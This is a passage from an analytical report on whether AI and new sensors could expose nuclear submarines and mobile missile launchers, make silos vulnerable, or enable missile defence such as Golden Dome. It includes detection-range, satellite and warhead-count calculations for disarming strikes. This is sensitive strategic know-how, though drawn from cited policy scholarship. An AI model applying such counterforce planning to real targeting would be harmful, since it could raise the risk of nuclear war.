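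The table extends this example to longer ranges and a larger ocean. The last row uses ranges closer to those of the early Cold War.

| Detection range | Fixed sensors to cover 20 million km² | Time for ten hunters to reach a 95% chance of finding a given submarine in 3 million km² | The same in 20 million km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 64,000 | 6 months | 3.4 years |
| 20 km | 16,000 | 3 months | 1.7 years |
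| 100 km | 640 | 3 weeks | 4 months |

A gradual improvement in detection can still matter in the smaller area. If AI doubled the detection range in Stefanick's example, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10 to 45 percent. The hunters would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had located the rest, and the defender would try to stop them. In the open ocean, the search would still take much longer than a patrol, even with the doubled range.

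### Active sonar, magnetism and neutrinos

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can hear the echo, and can move off. Better software also adds less range than it does for passive sonar, because the sound weakens on both the outward and the return journey. Under spherical spreading, a 6-decibel gain adds only about 41 percent to the range. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) describes a program that detected 89.5 percent of targets in fairly good conditions, with the signal ten times as powerful as the noise.

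A defender can worry less about revealing a transmitter in its own waters. It can place loud transmitters apart from silent receivers, so an intruder would hear the pulses without knowing where the receivers were. Stefanick expects fields of such sensors to be among the most cost-effective ways to detect submarines over the next 20 years, mainly for states protecting their own.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and sensors can detect this distortion from about 1 km away. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effects on atoms, could detect it from 6 km. Because the distortion fades with the cube of distance, they would have to be 216 times as sensitive, and covering 20 million square kilometres would still require about 177,000 of them. Sensors this sensitive are also easier to fool with decoys.

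Opinion on quantum sensors is divided. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that they could cancel the stealth advantage submarines have had for decades, and *The Impact of Quantum Sensing on Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises a similar possibility. But *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) notes that sonar still has a longer range and cites an assessment that quantum technology will have little effect on ballistic missile submarines. In the abstract for a talk at MIT, Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors do not address the technical limits that currently hold back detection. The sceptics have the better case, because greater sensitivity does little to overcome background noise or the size of the ocean. Quantum sensors may still have local uses. 19FortyFive reports that a Chinese team has designed an atomic magnetometer to remove the blind zones that conventional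 detectors have in the South China Sea, where the Earth's magnetic field runs nearly parallel to the surface.

Nuclear reactors also emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater almost unhindered and that a submarine cannot shield. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculates that a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would have a 51 percent chance of detecting a submarine passing at 18 knots, with a false alarm probability of about half a percent. On average it would record only 1.6 particles from the submarine. The expected number is proportional to the square of the submarine's speed, so at 6 knots it would be about 0.18. AI can do little to improve detection when the sensor usually records nothing from the submarine. Matching the Gibraltar performance across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would take about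 133 of these detectors.

### Looking from space

Satellites can already find submarines at the surface. The main candidates for finding submerged ones are lidar, which measures laser light reflected from below the surface, and radar, which might detect the faint traces a wake leaves on the surface.

China's Transparent Ocean programme, led by the Qingdao National Laboratory for Marine Science and Technology, has drawn attention to the first of these. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), an Australian National University study, cites a news report that the programme includes long-term work on satellite lasers to pinpoint submarines as deep as 500 metres. Chinese scientists described a related satellite mission, Guanlan, as a step towards a "transparent ocean", but its stated purpose is to study the upper ocean. Stefanick points out that such research needs less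 frequent passes and less dense measurements than tracking submarines would.

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 km a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second to land three on a submarine 10 metres wide. Stefanick estimates that this would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts. Clouds would still interrupt the track, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the time. Anything else about 10 metres across would produce a false contact, and a fairly weak light at the surface could blind or deceive the satellite.

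Radar works through cloud, but in simulations by Chinese researchers, the chance of seeing a wake falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. A patrolling submarine can stay slow and deep. Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite radar could detect one reliably with few false alarms, and Sanchez writes in an abstract that space-based sensors and lidar would each need advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future.

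### Undersea drones

Drones could carry sensors where crewed submarines are too few or too valuable to send. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that thousands of increasingly hard-to-see drones could one day expose American submarines. Drones also seem to depend more on AI than other detection methods do, because a drone on a long mission has to deal with currents, fishing nets and decoys by itself.

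A drone trailing a submarine needs endurance as well as autonomy. A study from China's Dalian Naval Academy estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, or for about 12 days. Ballistic missile submarines stay out for months, so a drone following one would have to hand over to another before its energy ran out, at a place nobody could predict. If drones can signal each other over 10 km, a relay across 10 million square kilometres needs one every 10 km, or about 100,000, plus many more in transit and under repair. Stefanick notes that this number depends on the range of secret communication, and that a signal loud enough to carry 10 km would probably reveal the drones. Small nuclear reactors would give the drones enough endurance, but making the reactors quiet would push the cost of each drone towards that of an attack submarine.

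Drones near their own coast avoid most of these difficulties. They can recharge at seabed stations, report through cables and use active sonar freely. Russia's Surrogat drone, with an advertised range of 1,400 km, is meant to imitate a submarine and lure hunters away.

### Open ocean and protected waters

American submarines hide in the Atlantic and Pacific, relying on distance and silence. Stefanick considers them "essentially invulnerable" at sea and expects them to remain so for at least 20 years. Russian and Chinese submarines have generally been easier to hear, and their ports lie close to American allies with sensors of their own. Both countries therefore keep most of these submarines in protected waters near home, which navies call bastions. Russia's are the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's are probably the South China Sea and Bohai Gulf. Longer-range missiles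 make this practical. China's JL-3 can fly roughly 10,000 km, enough to reach much of the western United States from either Chinese bastion.

A bastion is small enough for an intruder to search, but the defender is also searching for the intruder. Stefanick models this as two simultaneous random searches. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely in any hour to detect the intruder as the intruder is to find its target, the defender will make the first detection three times out of four. Adding sensors improves the defender's odds, and China announced in 2017 that it would spend about $300 million over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Even an intruder that finds its target may not be able to keep following it, because the submarine can lead its pursuer past a line of the defender's sensors.

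AI probably helps the defender more in these waters. Fixed sensors can record the same stretch of sea for years, and the defender knows which sounds came from its own ships. A foreign submarine on a short visit cannot collect training data of that quality. This is one of Stefanick's main reasons for expecting new technology to protect ballistic missile submarines more than it threatens them.

The hunter's best option is to follow each submarine from port, starting in peacetime, as the United States did in the Cold War. This takes many attack submarines. The US Navy had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, so assigning ten to each of the two rivals would take 40 percent of the fleet. In a war over Taiwan, commanders would want the same submarines to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

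American submarines could threaten China's nuclear deterrent even if the United States had no plan to disarm China. Chinese attack submarines and ballistic missile submarines share the same seas, so a campaign against the attack submarines could endanger the missile submarines, and Chinese leaders might not be able to tell which the Americans were targeting. One response is to limit submarine hunting in certain waters ("What a new agreement could limit, and how it could be checked").

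### Why the forecasts disagree

Bradbury and colleagues reach a very different conclusion from Sanchez and Stefanick. They rate transparent oceans by the 2050s as "likely" or better in most circumstances, and as "very likely" on some views of the evidence. They expect progress in hiding submarines to lower the chance of detection only from "very likely" to "likely".

Their method accounts for much of the difference. At a workshop, the team listed ten issues, such as batteries, computing, new sensors and underwater communication, and gave each outcome a starting probability of 50 percent. They then judged how strongly success in one area would lead to success in another. For example, if a state managed to combine its sensors into a dense network, they put the probability of transparent oceans at 90 percent. If methods of avoiding detection improved enough, they put the probability that the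 oceans would stay opaque at 75 percent. Finally, they added evidence from a sample of publications, weighted by reliability, and software combined the results. The sample included Coté's 2019 article *Invisible Nuclear-Armed Submarines, or Transparent Oceans?*

The model's ten issues do not include signal strength, detection range or the number of sensors. The team generally gave a 90 percent influence to fields that had advanced rapidly in recent decades and 75 percent to those that had advanced steadily. Fast progress in computing therefore makes transparent oceans more likely in the model, even if no detectable signal reaches the sensors. Williams, a member of the team, acknowledges in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* that the model is inherently subjective, and expects its conclusions to change as evidence arrives.

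The studies also differ in their standards. Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors can detect large objects in it. Stefanick asks whether a navy could find and follow a whole fleet through a long crisis or war while the other side jams, deceives and attacks its sensors. A navy might be unable to do this even in an ocean that Bradbury and colleagues would call transparent.

The physical estimates deserve more weight for the next 20 years, because they show what each sensor would have to achieve and how far it falls short. They are weaker guides to the 2050s. Sanchez and Stefanick can assess only proposed technologies, and Long and Green describe several experts who called a form of tracking impossible when the US Navy was already doing it. Bradbury and colleagues at least try to allow for discoveries that nobody can yet describe.

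Stefanick also argues that a surveillance system large enough to cover an ocean would be highly visible, so its targets would have time to prepare countermeasures. This is true of tens of thousands of sensors or a new fleet of satellites, but not of better software running on sonars that a navy already has, which is the only improvement Sanchez expects to work.

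## Finding mobile missiles and hitting silos

Land-based missiles are kept either in silos, which are easy to find but hard to destroy, or on mobile launchers, which rely on being hard to find because they are easy to destroy. Better guidance has already made concrete silos less protective, with little help from AI. AI could do more to expose mobile launchers, because the search for them produces far more images and signals than people can examine.

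### Accuracy against silos

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) estimates the chance that one American warhead destroys a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Between 1985 and 2017, that chance rose from 54 to 74 percent for a land-based missile and from 9 to 80 percent for a submarine-launched one. Lieber and Press's summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90 percent instead of 80 for the submarine-launched missile, probably because it assumes that 90 percent of missiles work rather than 80 percent.

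Accuracy matters so much because a warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive power. An attacker who halves the miss distance can therefore get the same effect from a warhead one-eighth as powerful (Press 2023, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*).

Improved accuracy has also made it practical to aim more than two warheads at one silo. An explosion near the ground raises a dust cloud that forms within 6 to 8 seconds, can destroy later warheads and takes about 20 minutes to settle. Warheads also have to arrive at least 3 to 5 seconds apart, so a third would probably run into the cloud, and for decades adding one helped little. But a missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust, so the warheads after it can still get through. The cloud protects a silo only when a warhead explodes and misses, which now rarely happens.

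In 1985, an attack with two warheads on each of 200 silos would have left about 42 intact. Press gives a pair of warheads today a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo, so 8 would survive the same attack. Lieber and Press calculate that the best American missiles could be expected to destroy all 200 if planners assigned a third warhead to each silo or quickly replaced missiles that failed after launch.

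An attacker could also kill fewer civilians. Lieber and Press modelled two attacks on five sites in North Korea. In the first, ten 455-kiloton warheads exploded at ground level and killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. In the second, twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploded in the air and destroyed the same targets with little fallout. If the sites were outside cities, the second attack killed about as many people as a conventional operation would. A leader with moral objections to a first strike might find the second attack easier to order.

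These models leave out launch on warning, which could empty the silos before the warheads arrive ("Warning, command and the time left to decide"). A state that doubts it could fire in time has a strong reason to make its missiles mobile. Paul Bracken writes in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* that nearly every nuclear state except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles since the 1990s, because precise weapons can destroy fixed sites.

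### How a mobile launcher survives

In peacetime, most launchers stay in garrisons that an enemy can locate. In a crisis they disperse along the roads, then make short moves between hiding places. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that they can hide under netting or bridges, or in tunnels. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) estimates that China's DF-31 missile and its launcher together are 18 metres long and weigh 56 tonnes, close to the limits for ordinary Chinese roads. China may have given up some range and explosive power so that the missile could use those roads. A launcher has to stop before it fires, and in one reported Chinese exercise the crew needed about half an hour to prepare.

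Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy. If a rival learns how to find the launchers, the force can become vulnerable very quickly, and its owner may not know.

The online writer pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack in peacetime could destroy Russian and Chinese launchers parked in their garrisons, without having to track them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that once a crisis begins, an enemy able to spot preparations for dispersal might strike before the launchers get away. According to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and doing so could provoke the attack it is meant to protect them from. Li proposes moving launchers occasionally in peacetime, under cloud cover, and keeping the warheads elsewhere until they are needed.

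### Following a launcher

Optical satellites take detailed pictures but need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that places on land have both about 30 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, and has two main modes. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed image, and works best on stationary objects. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by a slight change in the frequency of their echoes, but loses them when they stop, so anyone tracking a launcher has to switch modes whenever it parks.

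Drones can watch one area for hours, but air defences can shoot them down. Satellites that intercept radio signals can locate a launcher when it transmits, so crews use land lines or transmit in very short bursts. Hidden ground sensors can monitor a road junction for months, but they cover only that junction.

The record against mobile missiles is mixed. Long and Green, who documented the tracking of Soviet submarines, also credit the United States with progress against mobile missiles. Yet in the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, as the Belfer Center summary acknowledges.

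### What AI adds

AI can sort images much faster than human analysts and compare them with other data. Bracken expects any breakthrough to come from software that combines many sources rather than from a single sensor. These sources could include drone video, phone data, hacked security cameras, intercepted messages and new kinds of radar. The software might predict a launcher's next two stops. It might also distinguish a routine drive from preparations for war by checking whether senior officers and warhead units are nearby.

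A fast search can still mistake trucks for launchers and miss real launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 300,000 trucks that look similar. If a program recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher, it will report 99 real launchers and 300 false ones. An attacker can check the false alarms with drones, or even strike them with extra weapons, but the launcher that the program missed can still be used to retaliate.

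The software is also difficult to test. Fetter and Sankaran note that a state might not practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so its enemy can't know how well the software would cope with them in war. A long conventional war might give the enemy time to learn, but the lead-up to a nuclear war probably wouldn't. Press replies that only early AI was easy to fool and that programs will improve as they train on more data. This is a good answer to countermeasures already in use, but more peacetime data won't help much against ones a state has kept secret.

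### The effect of a gap in coverage

A launcher that moves at speed v for time t could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². At 60 km/h, shortening a gap in surveillance coverage from 20 minutes to 2 shrinks that circle a hundredfold, from about 1,260 square kilometres to about 13.

The launcher can also keep moving while a missile is on its way. Press notes that American nuclear weapons generally don't depend on outside signals for guidance, partly because an enemy could corrupt those signals. Without them, a ballistic missile can't follow a target that moves after launch. Li assumes that a submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 km away takes 14 minutes to arrive. The table combines this flight time with a launcher speed of 60 km/h and two of Li's other figures: China has 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre, and a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875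 km.

| Coverage before the attack | Time unobserved when the warhead arrives | Possible area | Roads in that area | Warheads to cover the roads | Warheads to cover the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 14 minutes | 616 km² | 105 km | 18 | 37 |
| 2-minute gap | 16 minutes | 804 km² | 137 km | 24 | 49 |
| 20-minute gap | 34 minutes | 3,632 km² | 617 km | 107 | 220 |

Roads bend and some are slow, so an attacker would often need fewer warheads. Under continuous coverage, two would be enough against a launcher moving at 20 km/h, the Chinese speed limit on minor roads in hilly country. AI could also narrow the search by predicting the launcher's route. If it ruled out nine-tenths of the possible roads after a 20-minute gap in coverage, the attacker would have as much road left to cover as after a gap of about 6 minutes. As with submarines, random routes would make such predictions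 less reliable.

Li concluded in 2007 that mobility alone could not protect a force of 20 launchers once the United States had located them, because the United States had about 3,000 warheads on missiles. It now has about 1,370. At 18 warheads per launcher, that is enough to cover 76 launchers, with none left for silos. An attacker facing a larger force would need weapons that arrive sooner or can correct their course in flight.

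Repeated gaps in satellite coverage make a mobile launcher harder to find than a single gap does. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* points out that a launcher's crew can predict when satellites will pass, move only in the gaps and hide the rest of the time. After three 20-minute drives at 60 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. An attacker who wants to destroy every launcher at once may therefore have to track them all for days or weeks beforehand, in all weather.

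### Roads, trees and radar

Roads reduce the area that must be searched, but buildings and trees beside them can hide a launcher. Li examined a proposed American system of 21 radar satellites in orbits about 1,000 km high. A launcher driving 3 metres from a row of 10-metre-tall buildings would be hidden until the satellite rose 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the moving-target radar could not distinguish it from the ground. Li puts the chance of detection on such a road at about one in four, and at almost zero where trees line both sides.

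Moving-target radar also loses a vehicle travelling at right angles to its line of sight. For a launcher moving at 20 km/h, the loss could last 36 to 100 seconds. If this happened as the launcher turned at a busy junction, the radar might not be able to distinguish it from other trucks afterwards.

China could also weaken the radar echo by putting a flat-sided metal cover over the launcher. Engineers measure the strength of an echo as an area, called the radar cross-section. Li calculates that 21 satellites are enough for a launcher with a cross-section of 10 square metres. The number rises to 50 at 2 square metres, 200 at 0.2, and 2,139 at 0.01, which is the theoretical limit for such a cover from most angles.

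### MacDonald's model

In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), MacDonald (2021) built linked models to work out when space radar could support an attack on mobile missiles. He designed satellite constellations and ran many randomised simulations to estimate how often they would detect a launcher. He then modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location and calculated how the attacker would cover the area where it could be with weapons. He applied the models to a peer of the attacker and to a weaker opponent, using data on real nuclear forces.

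MacDonald found that tracking would take at least 50 satellites, and more under some conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. He also identified countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that space radar was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he argued that scholars have assumed states operate their launchers badly. In his view, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect launchers today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

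The cost and the countermeasures are separate obstacles. Cheaper satellites would lower the first without affecting the second.

### Radar satellites in 2026

Radar surveillance from space has become much cheaper. In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, plus a similar amount to operate for 20 years. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one, so matching the 21 would take about 2,100 of them. Building them would cost $10–21 billion. Launching them would have cost about $12 billion at the Space Shuttle's price per kilogram, but would cost less than $300 million on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

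A larger fleet of small satellites would also shorten the gaps between passes. This is the most important change since MacDonald's thesis, because it gives mobile missiles fewer chances to move unseen. If AI took over much of the engineering, as pimpale expects, the price of the satellites could fall further.

The United States is building such a network. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, reports more than 200 satellite launches in the past few years, many of them for a new constellation in low orbit (NRO 2026). Machi (2026) reports in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* that the constellation now supports sensing and targeting from space. The mission includes tracking mobile missile launchers, tanks and trucks, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit*. The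 NRO and the US Space Force expected to field the capability in 2027, Everstine reported in *U.S. Space Force, NRO To Field Space-Based GMTI In 2027*. Defense Daily reported that it would go first to the command responsible for the Indo-Pacific, which includes China and North Korea.

The number of satellites already exceeds MacDonald's minimum, but not all of them carry radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations* describes a mix of payloads that includes communications. In a correction in Breaking Defense (2025), the Space Force said that the satellites due for launch over the following year could "enable" the tracking of ground targets but were not built for it. The United States can therefore probably afford the system MacDonald thought too expensive, but it may not have it yet.

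### Decoys and the advantage of the richer side

A state can disguise real launchers as ordinary vehicles as well as build fake ones. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like a common semi-trailer truck. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told this truck from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. They add that AI could generate false radio traffic, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Bracken also expects states to use AI to fake images, voices and intercepted messages.

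Lieber and Press nevertheless think the hunters will usually win this contest, because they tend to be richer than the states hiding missiles and because many countermeasures have drawbacks. A launcher that keeps radio silence is harder to find but also harder for its own government to command. If launchers avoid coastal roads to escape offshore drones, the hunters have a smaller area to search. A state that jams one sensor must still evade the others.

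The last argument depends on how much the sensors overlap. On a cloudy night in the interior of a large country, optical satellites are no use and drones may be unable to get close enough, which leaves space radar. The Stanton Foundation proposal therefore treats space radar as a single point of failure, because a state that can jam or deceive it reopens the gap in coverage, however many other sensors its rival owns. This favours countries hiding missiles if they are too large and well defended for drones to cover.

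### North Korea and the continental powers

Lieber and Press tested their argument on North Korea. They calculated that the 20 military and intelligence radar satellites of the United States and its allies could pass over the country as often as every 24 minutes, viewing about 90 percent of its roads on an average pass. Four drones circling 80 km outside the country could watch 54 percent of the roads continuously. Four stealth drones inside the country could inspect a suspected launcher on 84 percent of the roads within five minutes of an alert. Together, the two groups of drones could cover 97 percent of the roads.

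The Stanton Foundation proposal criticises Lieber and Press for underestimating how much a launcher can do in gaps of tens of minutes. The criticism is correct about the satellites, since a launcher driving at 60 km/h for 24 minutes could reach any point in an area of about 1,800 square kilometres. Lieber and Press also accept that launchers could shelter whenever a satellite approached, and their case relies heavily on the drones, which could watch between passes. The 97 percent is the share of roads the drones could observe, not the chance of recognising a launcher, and it excludes launchers hidden in tunnels. The stealth drones would also have to survive over North Korea.

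The same method would be much harder to apply to China, which has about 80 times as much territory as North Korea. Matching the density of stealth drones in the North Korean case would take about 320 drones in the air at all times, or fewer if China kept its launchers to certain regions. China and Russia also have strong air defences and weapons that can attack satellites. Against either country, a force searching for launchers would have to rely mainly on space radar, the sensor with the most serious known countermeasures.

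AI is therefore more likely to expose the mobile missiles of small nuclear states than those of Russia or China. Bracken thinks the most likely response is to build more missiles ("How states build and prepare in response to each other"). He also warns that Pakistan and North Korea have been slow to recognise how exposed their forces are becoming, or how easily a crisis could become a nuclear war if they sent out all their launchers.

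## Missile defence and the odds of disarming a whole arsenal

A government that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos in the same attack. Even if it had a good chance of destroying each weapon, its chance of destroying all of them would be much lower. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90 percent.

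| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all of 10 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Press estimates that the attack on 200 silos would leave about 8 intact on average. The chance that it would leave none is only 0.03 percent. The odds also multiply across types of weapon. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying all the submarines, a 90 percent chance of destroying all the mobile launchers and a 90 percent chance of destroying all the silos, it has a 73 percent chance of destroying all three forces.

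### When failures are linked

These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a single cause can decide many of them at once. For example, the attacker might track all ten submarines with the same software. If that software has a 95 percent chance of working against every submarine and a 5 percent chance of failing against every one, the chance of complete success is 95 percent instead of 60.

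In both cases, an average of half a submarine survives. But an attacker that misses any submarines will usually miss only one if failures are independent, and all ten if they are linked. Linked failures therefore make a perfect strike more likely and a failed strike far worse. They also make the odds harder to estimate, because a secret countermeasure that defeats the software might not become apparent until the war.

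Strategists disagree about whether a disarming strike must destroy every weapon to be worth launching. Winter-Levy described two views to 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that if even 10 percent of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the United States would suffer so much that destroying the other 90 percent would mean little. The "damage limitation" view, long part of American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes the second view might accept a lower chance of destroying the whole arsenal, and its rival can't be sure which view will prevail in a crisis.

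### Adding a defence

A missile defence would have to stop every warhead the first strike missed, and there could be many even if only one submarine escaped. In the online essay on counterforce, pimpale writes that a submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles, each with up to eight warheads. If 80 warheads escape and the defence stops each one with probability 0.9, the chance that none arrives is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02 percent, and on average eight get through. If the probability is 0.99, the chance that none arrives is about 45 percent.

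The next table combines the strike and the defence. It assumes ten submarines and 80 warheads from each one that survives.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | No warhead arrives, if each submarine is destroyed with 95% probability | The same, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 76% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99% |

A defence that stops nine warheads in ten would save many lives, but it would barely change the chance of escaping retaliation altogether. A defence improves that chance substantially only when it is nearly perfect or when very few warheads are left.

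The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, and pimpale estimates that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at one warhead would raise the chance to 96 percent if their failures were independent, but 44 interceptors can do that for only 11 warheads. A 99 percent chance of hitting each of 80 warheads would take six interceptors per warhead, or 480 in all. Even that might not be enough, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next.

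### The three phases of a missile's flight

A long-range missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, its engines burn brightly and its warheads are still attached. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for perhaps 20 minutes. The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and leaves less than 30 seconds for an interception.

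Midcourse defence has the most time and can protect a whole country from a few bases, but it must tell warheads from decoys. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead and can imitate its heat and radar signature. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors they waste. The atmosphere slows light objects and exposes them, but a battery that waits until then can protect only a small area. This is one reason Israel's success against short-range rockets is a poor guide to national defence. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* notes that Israel's Iron Dome protects an area the size of New Jersey and the United States is 450 times larger.

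Boost-phase defence avoids the decoys, but the interceptor has to be close to the launch site. For a site deep inside Russia or China, that means putting interceptors in orbit, where they move relative to the ground. Wright (2018), in *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, calculates that an interceptor with a speed of 4 km a second could reach about 800 km during a missile's boost phase. It would pass out of range of the launch site in about three and a half minutes. Keeping one or two interceptors within range of North Korea would take 300 to 400 satellites, and broader coverage would take 1,000 or more.

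The number of satellites needed depends heavily on how long the missile burns and how long the defence takes to detect it, identify it and release an interceptor. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) consider release times of 15, 30 and 45 seconds. The table uses their burn times and an interceptor speed of 4 km a second. Dividing the Earth's surface area by the area one interceptor can reach gives the rough number of satellites needed to keep one in range.

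| Missile | Burn time | Satellites per interceptor in range, 45-second release | The same, 15-second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 (Russian, liquid fuel) | About 255 seconds | 230 | 180 |
| Topol (Russian, solid fuel) | 186 seconds | 510 | 350 |
| Hypothetical fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 3,350 | 1,400 |

A real constellation could leave out the highest latitudes but would need overlapping coverage, so the numbers are most useful for comparison. Automation could cut the release time from 45 to 15 seconds, which would reduce the number of satellites needed against the Topol by about a third. If a rival then replaced its Topols with the fast-burning missile, the defender would need four times as many satellites. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build such missiles if it accepted a smaller payload.

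Lair and colleagues also warn that a 15-second release leaves almost no time for a human decision. A system that fast might attack a peaceful space launch. Controllable AI could make the same mistake if it misread its sensors.

### What AI could improve

AI could also help in the other two phases. Winter-Levy mentions predicting a missile's path, comparing data from several sensors to pick out real warheads, and finding new materials for lighter interceptors. According to pimpale's essay, software could improve most in the kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that steers into the warhead, because the current American design dates from the 1990s. The essay also proposes testing suspicious objects with laser pulses, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a warhead.

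As with mobile launchers, a rival can keep its best decoys secret until a war. Winter-Levy adds that the rival could alter its missile tests to mislead any program that learns from them. A laser that measures how an object moves is harder to fool this way, because the motion depends on the object's mass, but nobody has deployed one for this purpose.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is already trying to build a national missile defence, known as Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. President Donald Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against missiles from major powers as well as smaller states. In September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described a narrower priority: "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". Decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders. According to the Arms Control Association's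 *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage will connect existing systems by 2028, and the second will add new technology by 2035.

Golden Dome's command software is further along than its orbital interceptors. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that the first large tests covered the software and the links between sensors and interceptors. By then, twelve companies had passed ground tests of components for the orbital interceptors. Flight tests begin in 2027, and the Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that passes the next milestone.

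Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly meet Trump's order. The two figures are not directly comparable. The Pentagon had not released a design, so the budget office had to create its own, which it calls "one illustrative approach", as AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported.

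Funding is uncertain too. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators criticised the programme's reliance on one-off funding and asked for an independent cost estimate. In August, Guetlein warned that the programme was at risk if Congress could not agree on how to pay for it. In November, the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more in spending under a temporary budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

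The budget office's design includes 7,800 orbital interceptors that could engage only ten missiles at once. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's conclusion that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have. But a first strike could leave far fewer missiles to intercept. China's six ballistic missile submarines carry about 12 warheads each. A defence designed to stop a North Korean attack might therefore be roughly the right size to stop the missiles from one surviving Chinese submarine, so Chinese planners have reason to worry about it whatever its official purpose.

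### The cost-exchange argument

The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up, even if every interceptor works. The ratio was central to the Cold War debate over missile defence, which also produced the ABM Treaty ("What the ABM and INF Treaties limited, and how they ended").

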